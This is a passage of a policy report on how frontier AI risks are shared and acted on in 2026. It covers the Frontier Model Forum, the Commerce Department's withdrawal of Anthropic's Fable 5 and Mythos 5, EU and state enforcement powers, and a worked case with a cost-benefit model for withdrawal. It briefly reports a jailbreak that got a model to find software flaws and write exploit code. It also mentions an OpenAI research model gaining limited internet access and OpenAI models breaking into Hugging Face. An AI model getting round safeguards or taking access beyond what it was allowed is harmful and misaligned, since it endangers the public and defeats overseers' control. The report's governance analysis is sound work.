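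The act was also not written with AI models in mind. It clearly covers an attack on an AI company's servers and may cover some jailbreaks, but it would not cover a discovery that a model can help someone make a biological weapon. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about cyber and biological threats, loss of control over AI, and Chinese attempts to extract data. By mid-September the proposal was part of the annual defence bill, according to Claims Journal, which rated the chances of any AI proposal passing in 2026 as slim.

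Legal protection for sharing information would go too far if a company could avoid being sued for an accident by telling a rival about it. A better rule would protect the act of sharing but leave victims free to prove their case with other evidence. The Frontier Model Forum wants companies to be able to share information without triggering a duty to report. That is reasonable for near misses, as long as a company cannot avoid reporting a serious incident by discussing it in the Forum first.

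### Members who only listen

If companies share warnings only out of goodwill, each has a reason to take the others' warnings and offer none. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that only developers who contribute information should receive any. Other developers would see material on risks, accidents and safeguards, while only governments would see commercially sensitive details of how a company builds its models.

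Kolt and colleagues admit that the line is hard to draw. For example, a new method for making a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it also makes the model a better product. Reciprocity is also weak because a member can qualify by contributing something trivial. Six companies could each supply a well-known jailbreak every month and keep their worst discoveries to themselves.

One remedy is for the host to check whether members are withholding information. If an outside researcher publishes a serious flaw in a member's model, the host could ask when the company first knew about it. Kolt and colleagues also propose sending information on risks to independent experts in universities and civil society, who might notice when a company's reports omit something others have found.

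### The danger of telling more people

A collection of jailbreaks that helps engineers repair a model would also help a criminal attack it. If each company sharing the collection has a 1% chance a year of leaking it, the yearly chance of a leak is about 6% with six companies and about 26% with 30 (1 − 0.99^30). Sharing more widely alerts more companies but requires stricter rules about who sees what.

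Cybersecurity centres put colour labels on warnings to show how far recipients may pass them on. A red label restricts a warning to named people, while a clear one allows publication. AI companies could label warnings in the same way, and could often leave out the dangerous details. The test incidents suggest that such warnings can still be effective, because Anthropic only needed to know that OpenAI had had an accident to start looking for its own. A discovery about biological weapons is harder to share safely, since a company may need the details to test whether its own model has the same ability.

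### The companies outside the room

The developers of the strongest open-weight models, most of them Chinese, do not belong to the Forum. They may need its warnings early, since they cannot fix copies of a model that others have already downloaded. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the most capable models by four months, so a dangerous ability that appears in a member's model in January could appear by May in a model that anyone can download.

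The Frontier Model Forum has not named the other frontier companies it hopes to bring in. Admitting Chinese developers would be politically difficult in Washington, where the bill from Banks and Schiff treats Chinese attempts to extract data as one of the threats American companies should warn each other about. Members might also fear that a warning about a new ability would help a Chinese rival reproduce it.

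Nuclear operators managed something similar during the Cold War. In May 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, Soviet and Western operators met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators, through which they inspect one another's plants and share reports of accidents and near misses. Every company that runs a commercial reactor now belongs to it. But Soviet and American operators had never competed with each other for customers, and neither government expected to lose a technological race by explaining an equipment failure.

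## Who can stop an AI company, and how fast?

The members of a pool can warn each other about a dangerous model, but they can't make a rival withdraw it. On 12 June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours, using an export law that Congress had not written with AI models in mind. European law now lets regulators order a withdrawal too, though probably more slowly. The American states with frontier AI laws can mostly only demand information and seek fines.

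### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 three days earlier. Both used the same underlying model, which was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against such use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems.

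Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). After the government heard about their report, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Fable 5 or a second Anthropic model, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

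| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on voluntary government testing of frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department restricts both models, and Anthropic switches them off |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls |
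| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to the public |

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model tested could write the same demonstration code. If that is right, withdrawing Fable 5 did little to keep this ability from attackers. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but the government published no assessment for outsiders to compare with it.

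Anthropic responded to the order by training a new filter within 19 days. The filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with staff and computing power for testing. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it another reason to settle quickly.

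### A secret letter on uncertain authority

The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. It has often sent such letters to makers of computer chips and chip-making equipment, usually about particular customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) calls this letter's breadth unprecedented, because it covered every foreigner in the world.

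The legal basis was also new. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had published opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that remote use of software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department lacked that power. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but such a lawsuit can easily last longer than 19 days, so a court had little chance of correcting a mistake in time.

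Other parts of the government had little chance to correct the order either. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that it had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review applications for export licences. Skipping their review saves time but excludes the people most likely to object.

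Some observers suspected a political motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes without exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. According to Bove, Amodei had also reportedly resisted a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

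None of this proves that the order was a punishment. Anthropic itself had described an earlier Mythos model as too dangerous to release widely, so officials had reason to take a report of a jailbreak seriously. But the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so outsiders could not tell whether it acted for security or political reasons.

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) says that the order may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its greater concern is that a president could abuse a secret power, for example by giving one political party early access to a powerful model before an election, or by holding back a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. These cases are hypothetical, and the think tank firmly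 opposes Trump, but under the current arrangements the public might never find out if one of them happened.

### The voluntary framework

The executive order of 2 June lets developers show the government their frontier models up to 30 days before release, but states that it does not authorise any licensing or preclearance requirement. A second article in Just Security argues that the order could not lawfully have authorised one, because it relied on no statute that allows licensing.

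The withdrawal of Anthropic's models made the framework harder to refuse. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners because the government requested it, without receiving an order. The administration cleared the model for general release 12 days later, on 8 July. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concludes that the programme works as an involuntary approval system. That think tank is well to the right of the Center for American Progress, so the criticism does not come only from Trump's opponents.

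The administration reportedly completed the framework in early August but has not published it. Techdirt, citing Axios, writes that the government will measure models' hacking abilities with classified tests and that open models will reportedly be exempt. In October the law site Lawfare published *The Many Open Questions* by Conner (2026), who also wrote the Center for American Progress article. Conner points out that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who may read it, or whether participating companies can still share their models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests American models. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information.

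The government can easily justify keeping its tests classified, but it has a much weaker case for hiding which models are covered, how long a review can last and how a company can appeal.

### When a company stops itself

OpenAI has stopped some of its own work twice. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company now runs frontier training without live internet access and can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

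No outside body could act that fast. OpenAI's staff can see what a model is doing, control the computers it runs on, and stop it without proving anything to a court. But OpenAI also decides what counts as a reason to stop and when it is safe to start again. The pauses affected models still in development, so customers did not lose a product they were using. Withdrawing a popular model would hurt a company far more, and its managers would have a stronger motive to find the evidence unconvincing.

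A company that stops alone also gives its rivals time to catch up. If a company releases a new model every six weeks, eleven days is about a quarter of the time between releases. An order that applied to every frontier company would remove this disadvantage, but the June order named only Anthropic.

### What the EU can order

On 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office gained its powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, as scheduled (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The EU has delayed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software, until 2 December 2027, or until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

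*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers. The office can demand documents from a company. If the documents do not answer its questions, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. It can then require the company to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model. Before requiring any of these measures, the office can negotiate with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises binding.

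The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with an annual turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, or about 11 days of turnover.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). No public report of a fine or an order to withdraw a frontier model had appeared by early December.

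The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, suggests that penalties will take much longer. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and first fined it two years later. Under draft rules for the AI Act, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). These are maximums, and an urgent case could move much faster.

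A shortage of staff may delay the office more than procedure does. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a recommendation that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The office's job has also grown, because it now has sole responsibility for products that companies build on their own general-purpose models, such as ChatGPT (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

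### What the American states can order

California's Senate Bill 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, about what a company with revenue of $10 billion a year takes in every 53 minutes.

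California's SB 53 does not let the state withdraw a model. It also defines incidents narrowly, so that losing control of a model, for example, counts only if it causes death or injury. Pho (2026) points out in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In 2024, Governor Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Lobbying by technology companies then weakened SB 53, according to Winshell (2025) in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

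New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will give developers 72 hours to report an incident after determining that one has occurred. Fines will be up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law dropped the ban. Illinois's mandatory yearly audits could reveal a dangerous fault, though possibly months after a model's release.

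*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November study for the Carnegie Endowment, examines how California should carry out SB 53. It describes a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices, then checks whether their claims are true. It argues that California still needs more capacity for evaluation and a way to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks must be, and which incident reports to deal with first. Two members of the writing group have since moved to organisations with a direct stake in these questions, one to Anthropic and one to the Office of Emergency Services.

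The study's summary gives no count of incident reports. The law requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymised yearly summaries of these reports from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many incidents, if any, companies have reported.

California may soon ask more of AI companies. On 18 September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The agencies had to make recommendations on compulsory independent checks, auditors based inside companies, emergency shutdown and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state published its next steps on 18 November (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). New California laws usually take effect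 the following January (Moses, 2026), so a shutdown power that needs a new law could be more than a year away.

### A worked case

Suppose a company released a closed model two months ago. On a Monday morning, a university biologist finds that an oddly worded prompt makes the model explain how to get past a step where amateurs trying to make a dangerous virus usually fail. The biologist tells the company the same day. As far as anyone knows, nobody has misused the prompt yet.

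If the company takes the report seriously, it can block the prompt or switch off the model by the evening. The other arrangements matter most if the managers think the finding is minor, as Anthropic did in June, and keep the model running while they investigate.

| Arrangement | Who learns of it, and when | Who decides, and when | What they can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company alone | Safety staff, the same day | Managers, within hours (estimate) | A new filter or a complete shutdown |
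| Public ledger | Readers, days to months after the report (estimate) | Nobody | Nothing |
| Citizens' assembly | Members, at a meeting 3 to 12 months later (estimate) | Members vote on advice at the end | Nothing, unless a law gives them power |
| Citizen review board with a right to records | Members and their staff, in 1 to 4 weeks (estimate) | The board, 2 to 8 weeks after that (estimate) | A public answer from the company |
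| Frontier Model Forum | Safety teams at member companies, in 1 to 7 days if the company shares it (estimate) | Each member, for its own models | Nothing |
| California's SB 53 | The state, within 15 days or 24 hours, but only if the law's definition of an incident applies | The attorney general and a court, over months or years (estimate) | Up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act | The AI Office, in days to weeks if someone tells it (estimate) | The Commission, in weeks to months (estimate) | Repairs, restriction, withdrawal or recall; fines |
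| US export controls | Federal officials, in 1 to 3 days if someone tells them (estimate) | The Commerce Department, within days (in June, three days after release) | A licence requirement broad enough to force a shutdown |

The regulators have the strongest powers in the table but may be among the last to hear about the problem. California's and the EU's duties to report incidents apply mostly to harm that has already happened. Nobody has been hurt in this case, so the company could reasonably conclude that it has nothing to report. The AI Office would then depend on the biologist, an employee or a business customer to report the problem. The European Commission has set up confidential channels for complaints, for whistleblowers and for businesses that build on someone else's model.

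A ledger entry that described the prompt would teach attackers how to use it, so the company should log only a cryptographic commitment until it has fixed the flaw. Readers could not act on the commitment, but a year later it would prove that the company knew about the flaw on Monday, which could settle a lawsuit over harm done on Thursday.

Each of the Forum's members could try the prompt on its own models that week, sooner than any of the regulators could. If models from three of the six companies gave the same help, an order against the first company alone would leave attackers two others to use. Anthropic's tests in June suggest this is a realistic worry.

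### Acting before the evidence is complete

The biologist might be wrong. The advice might not work in a laboratory, or it might already be in textbooks. Specialists could need several weeks to find out, and a regulator has to decide what happens in the meantime.

Suppose that if the danger is real, each day the model stays available adds a 1 in 20,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is then $500 million a day. Suppose also that withdrawing the model costs its users and the company $25 million a day. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, withdrawal is worth its cost when

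*p* × $500 million > $25 million

which means when *p* is above 5%. A regulator who thought there was a 10% chance that the biologist was right should therefore withdraw the model, although nine out of ten such alarms would be false.

On these figures, a false alarm costs $475 million if it takes 19 days to clear up and $75 million if it takes three. This supports letting a regulator act on thin evidence but requiring it to test that evidence quickly. An order that expires after a few days unless the regulator shows its evidence to a judge would allow both. The June letter met neither condition. Anthropic received the evidence only verbally, and the public could not use the model again until 19 days later.

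The answer also depends heavily on the numbers chosen. If the daily chance of disaster were 1 in a million, the expected harm would be $10 million a day, and the regulator should leave the model alone even if it were certain that the danger was real. Because nobody has good estimates of these chances, officials and companies can disagree about a withdrawal without either side being careless.

### What each arrangement needs from the others

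A review board without a legal right to the company's records might never hear of the biologist's report. Khan suggests that companies file a confidential, unredacted version of each safety report with a regulator, which could check whether the public version was complete. A board with cleared staff could use the same file. But someone in government has to demand the file first, and a citizens' body can do that only if a statute gives it the power.

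The regulator needs outsiders just as much. The most sudden use of central power over AI so far began with a discovery by researchers at Amazon. Amazon sells its own AI models and is a major investor in Anthropic, so officials could not assume that its report was disinterested. They needed their own testers, which the Commerce Department has at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says the center's researchers later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

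Officials and companies also need a shared idea of how bad a jailbreak is. After the June episode Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points, which can be applied to the biologist's discovery:

| Criterion | Question | The biologist's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools? | High, if no other model gives the same help |
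| Breadth | How many different harmful tasks does it unlock? | Low: one step of one process |
| Ease of use as a weapon | How much skill and effort does an attack still take? | Moderate: the prompt works at once, but the laboratory work is hard |
| Discoverability | How easily can others find the technique? | Low until someone publishes it |

The companies designed the scale for cyberattacks, and this example shows a weakness in applying it to biology. A narrow jailbreak scores low on breadth, but it may supply the one step an attacker is missing. Companies also benefit from a scale that classes few cases as emergencies. If a citizens' assembly had already set the level of danger that justifies a withdrawal, specialists could check whether the companies' top score matches it.

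Public records could restrain the regulator as well as the company. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a clear but temporary power to restrict AI models, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. If the government had to publicly log every order, with its legal basis and expiry date, it could not restrict a company by private letter and deny it later. For classified evidence, it could log a cryptographic commitment, which would keep the evidence secret but let a judge check later that officials had not changed or added to it after issuing the order.

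Every arrangement in the worked case assumes that the company can still switch the model off, which it could not do if the model had open weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after such a release, but only at the right chokepoints. The only dependable time to stop an open-weight model is before its release, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state the power to block one.
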